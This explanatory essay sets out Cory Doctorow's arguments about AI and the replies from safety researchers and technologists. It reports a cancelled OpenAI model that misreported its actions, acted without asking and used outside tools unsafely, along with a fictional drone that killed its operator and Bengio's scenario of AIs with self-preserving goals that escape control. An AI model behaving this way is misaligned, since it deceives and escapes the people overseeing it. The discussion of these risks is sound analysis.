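# Criticisms of Cory Doctorow's views on AI and his replies

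## What Doctorow claims about AI

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction novelist, journalist and technology activist who has worked for about 25 years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms decay in stages. In June 2026 he published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, a short book on artificial intelligence and how to criticise it.

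Doctorow's claims are mostly about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Today's chatbots and AI agents are built on them. He thinks companies sell LLMs as substitutes for workers whose jobs LLMs can't do, and that a vast amount of investment depends on this sales pitch anyway. In a June 2026 interview, Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he described the book as in some ways "criticism of the criticism", because he believes many opponents of AI repeat the industry's advertising. This helps explain why some of his critics dislike the AI companies as much as he does.

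### From the 2020 columns to the 2026 book

Doctorow was skeptical of AI well before ChatGPT. *Full Employment* (2020), a column for the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, opens with "I am an AI skeptic." He saw no path from better machine learning to a general AI, and he didn't expect automation to cause a jobs crisis. Even if somebody built a general AI the next day, he wrote, the work of coping with climate change, such as moving coastal cities inland, would employ everyone who wanted a job for 200 to 300 years. A few months later, in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (2020), he called machine learning a useful tool for finding statistical correlations but denied that it leads to comprehension.

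Doctorow addressed the economics of AI later. In December 2023 he asked in another *Locus* column, *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, who would pay enough to keep the largest models running. In a September 2025 column, which he summarised on his blog in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he wrote about the people who have to work with the software. He spent that summer writing the book, and in December 2025 he presented its thesis in a 40-minute lecture at the University of Washington, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*.

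### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow takes the terms "centaur" and "reverse centaur" from automation theory. A centaur is a person who chooses to use a machine as a helper and stays in charge of the work, such as someone driving a car or using autocomplete. A reverse centaur is a person made to serve a machine, working at its pace and often taking the blame for its errors. His standard example is the Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the cab track the driver's eyes and mouth, and the system docks points for looking the wrong way and reports missed quotas to the boss. The driver is there only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

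He uses the distinction to explain why AI makes some people miserable while others are delighted with it. In 2025 the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide full of books that a chatbot had made up. The freelancer credited with the list was also credited with most of the 64-page supplement around it. Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, had compiled similar lists as an intern, but in a team of three, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to be an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's phrase for someone who is there to absorb the blame. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone ordered the man to use AI, but infers from the workload that he must have had to. Doctorow himself, by contrast, once ran a transcription model on his laptop to track down a podcast quotation, checked the result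 against the audio, and had no quota to meet.

Doctorow draws a general rule from this. He told Jacobin in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* that what a machine does matters less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to."

Doctorow objects to inevitabilism, the practice of presenting one possible use of a technology as the only one. He calls it "vulgar Thatcherism", after Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative. He argues that Mark Zuckerberg wants people to believe that friends can't talk online without Facebook listening in. AI executives, he says, want people to believe that the tools can only be used to displace workers, because the executives raise money on that promise. He therefore advises people to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses", a line from the book that Pennisi quotes in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*.

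Doctorow applies the same rule to copyright, which puts him at odds with many fellow artists who want a new legal right to control whether AI companies may train on their work. He expects the handful of companies that dominate publishing, film and music to make artists sign over that right in standard contracts, collect the fees, and then use the resulting models against the same artists. He would rather American law let all the workers in an industry bargain jointly with all its employers, as the screenwriters did in their strike.

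### The salesman and the radiologist

In the lecture, Doctorow argues that AI can't do people's jobs, but that a good salesman can persuade their bosses to replace them with it anyway. His example is radiology, and he starts with a use of AI he would welcome. A hospital keeps all its radiologists, who each read about 100 X-rays a day, and gives them an instant second opinion from an AI. If the AI suspects a missed tumour, the radiologist looks again. Each radiologist might then read only 98 X-rays a day, and care would cost more but improve.

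Nobody, he says, is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology dearer. The pitch he imagines a salesman making to the head of a hospital group goes like this:

- Fire nine in ten of the radiologists and save $20 million a year.
- Pay the AI company $10 million of that and keep the other $10 million.
- Have the remaining doctors approve the AI's diagnoses at a speed no human could match.
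- When the AI misses a tumour, blame the doctor who signed.

The figures come from an invented sales call, not a real hospital's accounts, and Doctorow's argument doesn't depend on the exact amounts. To explain why the remaining doctors can't simply catch the errors, he points to what he calls automation blindness, which is people's inability to stay alert for things that rarely happen. Airport screeners, for example, find water bottles all day but miss the guns that government testers smuggle past them.

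His second example is software. An LLM writing code may call on a library (a ready-made piece of code) that doesn't exist but whose name fits the usual pattern. Attackers can predict the name, publish a malicious library under it, and wait for programs to load it. A senior programmer might notice, but he says senior programmers are the people bosses most want to replace, because they are expensive.

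Doctorow's claim has changed since 2020, when he doubted that there would be a jobs crisis at all. By the end of 2025 he was saying that bosses had fired 500,000 technology workers in three years, while still denying that AI could do their work. Layoffs alone therefore can't refute him, but evidence that the software does the dismissed workers' jobs well would refute at least the part of his claim about what AI can do. He allows that an AI that could do the job "would still be a problem", since someone would have to decide what happens to the people it displaced. In *Why businesses lie about AI* (August 2026), he still called the evidence that AI is "changing everything" thin, and wrote that if Donald Trump cut a foreign country off from American chatbots, its ministries and companies would carry on as before.

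### The bubble

Doctorow says AI can't do what its sellers promise, and his explanation for why it still attracts so much money starts with the stock market. Investors pay far more for shares in a company they expect to grow than for shares in one that has stopped growing. By his figures, the retailer Target trades at about ten times its yearly earnings and Amazon at 36 times. A growing company can also issue highly valued shares to buy rivals and pay staff, while a mature company has to find cash.

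A firm with 90% of the search market, like Google, has little of that market left to win, and its share price falls sharply once investors decide that its growth is over. Facebook lost about $240 billion of its value in one day in early 2022 after reporting slightly slower American growth than it had forecast. Doctorow argues that large technology firms therefore need a steady supply of new growth stories, and that AI is one of these, following cryptocurrency and the metaverse. In his account, the executives' main aim is to keep investors persuaded until the next story arrives. Winning their bets is a secondary aim, though he doesn't accuse them of expecting to lose.

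Doctorow argues that the AI story is so large because it counts the wages AI could replace. Anita Jain's review of the book in the Washington Monthly reproduces its sample calculation. There are 32,000 American radiologists with an average salary of $360,000, and a boss might pay 80% of that for an AI substitute, which comes to $9.2 billion in total. Repeating this for every occupation gives a total close to the $16 trillion that Morgan Stanley has attached to AI, all of which depends on AI being able to replace the workers. (In the lecture, Doctorow gave the bank's figure as $13 trillion and the AI company's share as half the salary.)

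In 2023 Doctorow was already certain that AI was a bubble, but less certain what would remain after it burst. He argued that high-stakes uses such as driving and medicine need close human supervision, which offsets the savings. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, employed 1.5 remote staff for each car on the road. Low-stakes uses, such as drawing pictures of game characters, don't pay much. He doubted that the two together could earn enough to keep the big models running, but said he wasn't sure. Two years later he told the Washington audience that the bubble would burst and most of the companies would fail. He gave no date, which makes the prediction hard to test. He told Salon that the bubble had doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion since he wrote the book, and he takes this as a reason to burst it soon, before the damage grows.

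Some bubbles leave useful things behind. WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed in a huge fraud, left fibre-optic cable in the ground that now carries Doctorow's home internet connection. Cryptocurrency, he thinks, will leave next to nothing. He puts AI nearer to WorldCom and expects three things to survive:

- Open models, whose files anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer, for jobs like transcribing audio, describing images and summarising documents.
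- Cheap graphics chips from bankrupt data centres, which climate scientists and film-effects artists could buy for a fraction of their price.
- People who learned applied statistics at investors' expense.

Doctorow has grown more hopeful about open models. In the 2023 column he warned that the small models derive from the big ones, so a crash could cut off the supply of better small ones. By September 2025 he was writing that what these models can do "will only expand", thanks to volunteers who keep finding new uses for them. He doesn't say whether he still worries about the supply of better models.

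### Criti-hype

Doctorow also holds that frightening talk about AI helps to sell it. The idea comes from the technology critic Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and so helps to advertise them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's description of critics who accept the boosters' claim that society is about to be transformed and disagree only about whether that is good.

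Doctorow took up the word in 2021 and has applied it to Facebook. He thought critics who accused the company of hacking its users' brains were confirming what its sales staff told advertisers, which was that Facebook could make people buy things and was worth a 40% premium. In June 2023 he applied the word to AI. A US Air Force colonel had told a conference about a simulated drone that killed its own operator for interfering with its mission, then admitted that the simulation never happened. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (2023), Doctorow asked why an officer would invent a story that seemed to discredit his own department, and answered that a drone clever enough to turn on its operator is also a very powerful weapon.

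Doctorow also doubts that current methods can lead to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. He thinks they can't produce a mind at all. Later that year, in *The real AI fight* (2023), he accused the people who want to speed AI up and the effective altruists, many of whom fear it, of sharing a single foolish belief. In the lecture he added two reasons why AI executives should welcome warnings of doom. An AI powerful enough to end the world sounds like one that could make a great deal of money, and a ban on exterminating humanity would cost companies nothing because none of them plans to profit from it.

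Doctorow's argument allows that the people who worry about AI may be sincere. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (September 2026), he described AI company staff who have terrified themselves, like people holding a flashlight under their chins, and who keep hiring a sales force while fretting about a 10% chance of ending humanity. He is accusing these staff of self-deception, which is a different charge from marketing.

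He also applies the argument to his allies. He says that artists who claim image generators will take their jobs are advertising the generators to bosses, although illustrators earn so little in total that replacing them all would barely show in an AI company's accounts. He told Salon that calling AI immoral in itself treats it as an extraordinary technology, which is what its investors want to hear.

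### What he grants, and how reviewers received the book

Doctorow considers AI an ordinary and sometimes useful technology, something like a plugin for a word processor. He accepts that it sometimes finds tumours that radiologists miss, and that it helps experienced programmers who choose their own tools with fiddly, easily checked tasks, such as making a web page display properly in every browser. He calls opposition to statistical inference as such "weird". In *Human cost of AI bubble outweighs tech's potential* (2026), a review of the book, Field begins by pointing out that Doctorow isn't exactly against AI, which some of his critics miss.

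Reviewers have mostly liked the book. Solove, in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), calls it "provocative and essential", and Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* calls it wonderful. Jain thinks it is worthwhile but less original than Doctorow's previous book, *Enshittification*, and finds that two of its sentences settle whether AI might become conscious or destroy humanity. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* is more reserved. It recommends the book as an accessible introduction but says it settles none of the debates it enters.

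Advocates of AI safety, among them the reviewer in *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, reject Doctorow's cynicism about their movement and argue that the risk of catastrophe was not invented for marketing. Technologists such as Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025), reply that he misunderstands what AI is and where it is going. Some writers complain that people now use "enshittification" for almost anything they dislike. People who refuse to use language models object to his using one and to his dismissing their refusal as "purity culture". Hähnel discusses this dispute in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)* (2026).

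## The objection that extinction risk is not marketing

Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, a blog post of April 2026, called the fear of intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". ("Doomer" is a common and rather dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy humanity.) The sentence can carry three different claims:

- AI companies gain from talk of danger.
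- The danger is therefore an invention.
- Current methods can't produce an intelligent machine, so there is nothing to fear from one.

The danger can be real even though AI companies profit from talk about it, just as burglary is real even though alarm companies profit from talk about burglary. Doctorow's post starts from his disbelief in machine intelligence, then offers marketing as one reason people talk about the danger anyway. His case therefore depends on whether he is right about the methods. The marketing claim is still worth testing separately, because many people believe it and some evidence emerged in 2026.

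### What the companies gain

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw this as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

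"We have no plan" is an odd thing to tell investors, but anyone determined to read warnings as advertising can read that one the same way. Statements alone therefore won't settle much, and it is more useful to look at how much the warnings hurt the companies.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. Zeff explains why in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. The model could complete harder tasks without human help than earlier ones, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what people want. It misreported its actions more often. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

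Cancelling a launch is more expensive than giving an interview, so this is decent evidence that people inside OpenAI act on the results of their safety tests. It is weak evidence about extinction, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and a company might hold it back for that reason alone. OpenAI could still have benefited from the publicity, since readers of the same article learned that it expected its next models to be even more capable.

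Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had by then joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, as The Irish Times noted in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a call is easy to make until somebody tries to enforce it. In November, a group of nonprofits tried, by suing OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked a San Francisco judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint relies partly on the companies' own statements that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

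This lawsuit complicates one of Doctorow's arguments. He told his Washington audience that executives can safely welcome warnings of doom because a ban on exterminating humanity would cost them nothing. The plaintiffs are using the executives' own warnings to seek a ban on new models, which would cost the companies a great deal. Still, the complaint contains only allegations, so it can't show that the warnings are true. Executives may also have talked up the danger for profit and misjudged the consequences. Doctorow could add that the plaintiffs believed the advertising, but he would then have to address the rest of their complaint, in which they also cite cyberattacks and other harm that AI systems have already done.

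### Who was worried first

The claim that AI companies invented the danger is historically wrong. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the researcher Katja Grace describes going to stay with people worried about AI in 2009, when she counted about twenty of them in the southern part of the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016, Grace led a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

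Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the race to superintelligence stopped. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they accept that chief executives deserve some cynicism, but argue that whether a danger is profitable to discuss has no bearing on whether it is real. They say they told Altman and Elon Musk before OpenAI was founded that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also point out that executives often play the danger down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but before Congress in 2023 he talked about privacy, disinformation and jobs without mentioning that threat.

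Neither Grace nor Yudkowsky and Soares name Doctorow. They are answering a popular belief that is cruder than his. A reader who commented on Grace's post took a position closer to what Doctorow can defend. The reader thought the companies obviously didn't invent the risk, but couldn't rule out that they were using it.

Doctorow has nonetheless blurred the distinction between the campaigners and the companies. He wrote *The real AI fight* in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Commentators were presenting the affair as a battle between effective altruists, who wanted AI developed cautiously, and accelerationists, who wanted it developed fast. Doctorow followed the technology writer Molly White in treating the two camps as similar in outlook, and both as far removed from people who worry about biased algorithms, hidden low-paid labour and the rights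 of artists. That is a fair point about whose concerns get attention. But he also wrote that both camps planned to make money selling AI tools, and he attributed to the "AI safety" crowd a "self-serving marketing claim" that *their* software was about to become self-aware. That may describe a faction within OpenAI, but it does not describe Grace and her twenty acquaintances in 2009, who had no software to sell.

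### Horses and locomotives

Doctorow first made his claim about methods in July 2020, when he wrote that he could no more see a path from better machine learning to a general AI than from better horse-breeding to an internal combustion engine. In 2023 he changed the engine to a locomotive. In the 2026 book he writes that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive" and that more chips and training data won't make a superintelligence.

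Doctorow explained the reasoning behind the joke in his November 2020 column. He argues that machine learning finds correlations without any theory of what causes them. A doorbell camera that has learned the usual arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth will alert its owner to a face in melting snow, because it detects the pattern without understanding what a face is. Some important factors also never get into the data. That August, a group of physicists modelled the spread of the coronavirus at Albion College in Michigan and put the worst case at 100 infections. By Doctorow's account, the count passed 700 within days because the model left out things like drunken student parties.

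Doctorow then offers a better analogy than the horse, comparing machine learning to a blacksmith's hammering. Long before anyone built an internal combustion engine, people understood pistons and knew that gases expand. A superb blacksmith could have hammered out something close to a working piston if he threw away enough failures. But better hammering would never have made the engine reliable, because that took casting and machining, which are different processes.

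The blacksmith analogy explains Doctorow's view but doesn't show that it is right. Some technologies do reach a limit that only a new method can overcome, but the two sides disagree about whether statistical learning is one of them, and evidence about blacksmiths can't settle that. The evidence about AI has also changed since 2020. Axios describes large advances within a single year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research.

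The analogy also leaves open that another method could work, since somebody did eventually invent machining. Doctorow says that as a materialist, someone who thinks minds are the product of physics and chemistry, he accepts that people might one day build something that does what a mind does. So even if he is right about today's methods, his argument rules out only those methods. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, raised this difficulty in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he wrote that nobody can be sure that some trick added to current methods won't be enough. The essay doesn't mention Doctorow.

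### The review on the Effective Altruism Forum

The most direct reply to the book from the safety side is a July 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. The reviewer is a newcomer and long-time fan of Doctorow who had just finished a week-long course on AI strategy. They say they aren't highly qualified and mainly want to start a conversation. They also disclose that they used an AI model to draft the section answering the claim that the risk is invented, particularly its technical references. The review therefore has no expert authority, but some of its arguments hold up without it.

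The review's first objection is that Doctorow keeps talking about consciousness. His passage about the mare and the locomotive is about whether a "word-guessing app" could become a conscious being. The reviewer replies that a virus isn't conscious and a corporation may not be either, yet both can do enormous damage. Bengio made the same argument in 2024. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a system has "true" intelligence, only what it can do and what goals it has.

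The reviewer also complains that Doctorow never explains where the chain of arguments for catastrophe breaks. Bengio's essay gives one version of such a chain:

- Researchers build an AI as good at AI research as the best humans.
- Its developer runs hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and progress speeds up sharply.
- The resulting systems have goals that conflict with human interests, because somebody gave them such goals or because self-preservation turned out to be useful for some harmless-looking task.
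- People can't write instructions precise enough to rule this out, any more than legislators can write laws without loopholes.

The complaint is a little unfair, because Doctorow does say that he rejects the first step of the argument. But he doesn't address the evidence for that step, such as research showing that models improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power. The reviewer grants that this evidence doesn't prove a general AI is coming, and concludes that Doctorow might reasonably find the skeptical side stronger but hasn't justified his certainty.

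The last objection requires neither machine consciousness nor a sudden takeover. Some safety researchers, among them Kulveit and colleagues, worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which institutions hand one decision after another to machines, each time for sensible reasons, until people no longer have the skill or the standing to take the decisions back. Doctorow's reverse centaurs look like an early stage of that process. His radiologist, who approves diagnoses too fast to check them, still signs the form but has lost control of the judgement. The reviewer therefore wants reverse centaurs counted as part of the case for AI safety. Doctorow would struggle to dismiss this argument, since he supplied the examples. He has no reply to the review on record.

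### The Montreal panel and Pascal's wager

Doctorow has answered Bengio, though. The two spoke in Montreal on 10 April 2026 at a free public discussion, the McGill Institute for the Study of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The filmmaker and organiser Astra Taylor was the third panellist, and Nahlah Ayed of the Canadian broadcaster CBC moderated. The discussion aired later that month as *Will AI save us or damn us?* (2026).

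Doctorow says Bengio was certain that AI was about to become "superhuman". Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to develop safe, open and auditable AI as an international "digital public good". He said that without a public-spirited version of AI, manipulation and surveillance would cause enough chaos to threaten civilisation. Several times he insisted that the mere possibility made it wildly irresponsible not to act. In an interview for a podcast episode by Wiblin, he said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong "is not acceptable to me".

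Doctorow told the audience he wasn't worried about any of that. The fears he lists in the post are about AI that fails. He fears that when the bubble bursts, the chatbots that replaced workers will disappear, after the workers have scattered and taken their know-how with them. He compares AI to asbestos that society is packing into its walls and that later generations will have to dig out.

Doctorow also makes the comparison with Pascal's wager in the post, but he admits he didn't make it on stage, so Bengio had no chance to answer it there. Pascal argued in the 17th century that a rational person should live as if God exists, because the believer gives up a few pleasures if God doesn't exist but gains heaven and escapes hell if God does. Doctorow says people have been finding flaws in this argument for over 350 years, and he adds one for the AI version by asking "how do you know when you've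 lost?"

Doctorow argues that believers in a godlike AI never have to admit defeat, because they can always ask for more resources. He writes that humanity has already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to summon a god from "the word-guessing program", and none has appeared. Altman, he says, wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion, and if that fails too, Musk proposes to take the planets apart and enclose the sun in solar collectors. In Doctorow's view, if one sun weren't enough, believers could go on to ask for two, or two thousand.

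This is a good complaint about the people building AI, but it doesn't have much to do with Pascal's wager. The wager multiplies a probability by a payoff. If the payoff is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so the evidence stops mattering. That is why the argument seems like a trick. When the loss is finite, the size of the probability matters. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a one-in-a-billion chance is an expected loss of eight.

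Bengio had replied to the comparison with Pascal's wager in 2024, two years before Doctorow made it. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which he considered far too high for Pascal's kind of reasoning. He added that the losses needn't be infinite to be unacceptable. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar case without naming Doctorow. Brennan, a blogger who doubts the higher estimates and would guess "maybe 1%", observes that this is roughly the share of people with red hair. Brennan argues that people reason about such chances all the time, and begin to confuse themselves somewhere around one in a billion. At one in a sextillion, they would also have to consider other very unlikely possibilities, such as human extinction clearing the way for a species of blissfully happy, virtuous crabs.

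None of this proves that the risk is 1% or 5%. Those numbers are opinions, and Bengio says that surveys alone shouldn't drive policy. Doctorow presumably thinks the risk is close to zero, and if he is right, the comparison with Pascal's wager is apt. But the comparison isn't an independent argument, because he needs his argument about horses and blacksmiths to show that the risk is that low.

Doctorow's question about when to stop spending in pursuit of a godlike AI also mostly doesn't apply to Bengio, who isn't calling for that spending. Bengio argues for precaution, meaning that nobody should run experiments that might create an uncontrolled AI until somebody can show how to control one. That position has a stopping point, which is a convincing demonstration of control. The question does apply to him in one respect, because LawZero also aims to build AI, and someone could fairly ask how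 long the public should support that effort if the dangerous machines never arrive.

### Corporations as artificial life

In the friendlier second half of the post, Doctorow writes that he too fears artificial lifeforms that humans made and can no longer control. He says these already exist as limited liability corporations, which corrupt public knowledge and have captured legislatures, courts and agencies. He had developed the idea in earlier posts on his blog, Pluralistic. In one, he described corporations as "slow AIs" and their executives as collaborators with alien invaders. In another, *Rights for robots*, he argued that giving corporations the legal rights of persons had been a disaster and that nobody should repeat the mistake with chatbots.

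The comparison supports his politics but undermines his argument about superintelligence. If a corporation can escape human control and endanger the species without being conscious, then something can be dangerous without a mind of its own. Doctorow could answer that a corporation's intelligence comes from the people who work for it, while software has no such source. That difference is real, but it leaves open what the software can do.

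Bengio wants international digital public goods to guard against a future artificial lifeform. Doctorow wants them now, as free, open and auditable replacements for American platforms and for the software inside devices. He gives the example of Donald Trump cutting Denmark off from Microsoft's office software and from Apple's and Google's phone systems in order to take Greenland. Doctorow ends by proposing that he and Bengio build these public goods together and use them against the corporations first. Defeating the corporations, he argues, might leave the people trying to summon the "evil god" without the means to do so. If the threat remains, he promises to help Bengio fight it with an army of experienced builders.

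Bengio would agree with much of this. He wrote in 2024 that everyone who wants strong AI regulation should unite, whichever harms they fear most. But Doctorow can take on the corporations first because he doesn't expect the other threat to arrive. Bengio thinks it could be only a few years away, and that laws and treaties may take decades.

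## The objection that AI can already do much of the work

Some of Doctorow's critics think he is wrong about the software people already use, whatever happens with superintelligence. In a December 2025 essay, Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who writes about AI, called the Washington lecture "brilliantly written and highly misguided".

### Miessler's essay

Miessler says he cheered many times while reading the lecture. He calls the reverse centaur analogy "phenomenal" and agrees that a radiologist kept on to take the blame would be in a nasty position. But he treats the reverse centaur as a stage in a longer process. Amazon's delivery workers used to drive cars. He expects them to sit in mostly automated cars next, then in cars that need people only a little, until a robot does the whole job. He puts the reverse centaur about three-quarters of the way along. Doctorow thinks workers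 can fight the making of reverse centaurs because it is a choice bosses make, but Miessler thinks the job will disappear whatever anyone chooses.

He expects most jobs to disappear permanently, especially once robots improve, so he calls Doctorow's advice harmful. He says people who hear that AI is a scam that will blow over won't bother to learn it, and compares the advice to telling people in the 1980s not to worry about computers. He also finds it childish to blame companies for layoffs. He argues that companies hire people when they have no other way to get the work done, and that AI now gives them one. He would rather Doctorow helped with questions such as what an economy looks like when capital can do the work of labour.

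Miessler misreads the lecture in places. He says Doctorow expects the crash to reverse the job losses, but Doctorow's actual view, which Miessler reports a few paragraphs later, is that it will be very hard to hire the people back. Miessler also quotes Doctorow's joke about cryptocurrency leaving behind "worse monkey JPEGs" as an example of AI hatred, although Doctorow was contrasting cryptocurrency with AI, which he expects to leave useful things behind. Miessler accuses Doctorow of not knowing what AI can do, but cites no test or workplace where it does the job.

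Still, Miessler has a good point about the crash. If software does a job acceptably, a fall in AI shares won't bring the job back, because the software will still exist. Doctorow expects open models to survive the crash, so his fear that the replacement chatbots will vanish makes sense only if those jobs need much larger models than the open ones.

No reply from Doctorow to Miessler is on record. Others in technology liked the lecture. Manton (2025), in *Reverse centaurs*, was nervous about reading it because writing on AI tends to go to extremes, but recommended it to both enthusiasts and skeptics.

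### Predicting the next word

Miessler objects most to Doctorow's line that all AI does is "calculate the most probable word to go next". The line is roughly right about how an LLM produces text. The model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, picks a likely one, and repeats. But this description doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. Developers train models further by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly, so a model's output needn't simply imitate what people have already written.

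Doctorow still held this view in October 2026, when he explained it at greater length in *Is There Life After AI?* in Jacobin. He said older AI programs contained a model of their subject, such as a chessboard with its pieces and rules. LLMs, he argued, have no such model, so he calls them "theory-free", and their developers deal with rare cases by adding more data and computing power. As a result, he said, an LLM playing chess will sometimes put a piece on a square that already holds one of its own.

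In the same answer, he mentioned that doctors prescribe some medicines because they know the medicines work, even though they don't understand how. That example weakens his case, because if a drug can cure people before anyone has a theory of it, a program without a theory might also do a job well, and the way to find out is to test it.

### Why Doctorow thinks only experts can use chatbots safely

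In *Discernment*, a July 2026 blog post, Doctorow gave a better reason for caution, which doesn't depend on how the programs work. He had read a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He wrote that it was very impressive "as far as I can tell", but his mathematics stops at first-year calculus. If someone had also shown him an equally opaque exchange between a chatbot and a crank, he couldn't have said which conversation made sense.

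His argument goes like this:

- Chatbots always produce some defective output, and some of the defects are hard to spot.
- Only a person who already knows the subject well can separate the good output from the bad. Doctorow calls this ability discernment.
- Students don't yet know the subject, which is why they are studying it.
- So chatbots can be useful to experts, but asking students to learn from their explanations is "incoherent and dangerous".

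Doctorow would let a chatbot on his own computer search his 1,683 blog posts for one he half remembers, because he would recognise it at once. His daughter's mathematics teachers had only one set of tests, so they never let students take their papers home for fear that the questions would leak. He suggests that a chatbot could write a new test and answer key for every class, and the teacher could check them.

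Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, gives an example that fits Doctorow's argument well. A couple of days after the counterexample appeared, Cook asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude wrongly corrected him, saying that nobody had found a counterexample. Cook knew this was false, but a student might have believed it.

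The argument about teaching is weaker than it looks, because students can't judge their textbooks or teachers either. They rely on other people to check them. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody has checked the one a student is reading. That is a real drawback, but how much it matters depends on how often the answers are wrong, and Doctorow gives no estimate.

The argument also offers workers less reassurance than he might like. If a chatbot makes experts faster, an employer with ten of them can keep three for their discernment and dismiss the other seven.

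### The Jacobian counterexample

The conjecture that Doctorow couldn't follow dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial functions that turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the function can be reversed within a small region around any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial function can reverse the original everywhere.

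Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the function that refutes it, written here with x, y and z as the three inputs:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so that output doesn't determine the input. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables. Tao notes that the two-variable case is still open.

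Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the function using the company's model Claude Fable 5. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the function. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha said this was probably the biggest conjecture up to then in which AI had played a significant role.

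The function was hard to find but is easy to check. Anyone who can handle fractions can put the three points into the formula, and a student with first-year calculus can work out the determinant with some patience. Doctorow could have confirmed the result himself, but he couldn't have judged the explanation in Tao's conversation, which is what he was writing about. His argument applies much better to explanations than to answers that are easy to check.

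For longer proofs, a machine can now do much of the checking. Lean is a computer language in which a program confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that someone had already checked the counterexample in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it separately in a similar system, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They used AI to help write their proof, but this didn't make the check less reliable, because Isabelle accepts or rejects a proof no matter who wrote it.

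That October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% came with proofs written in Lean, as code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, so checking still matters. Even when a proof passes Lean's check, an expert still has to decide whether the statement is the one people meant to prove and whether anybody should care about it.

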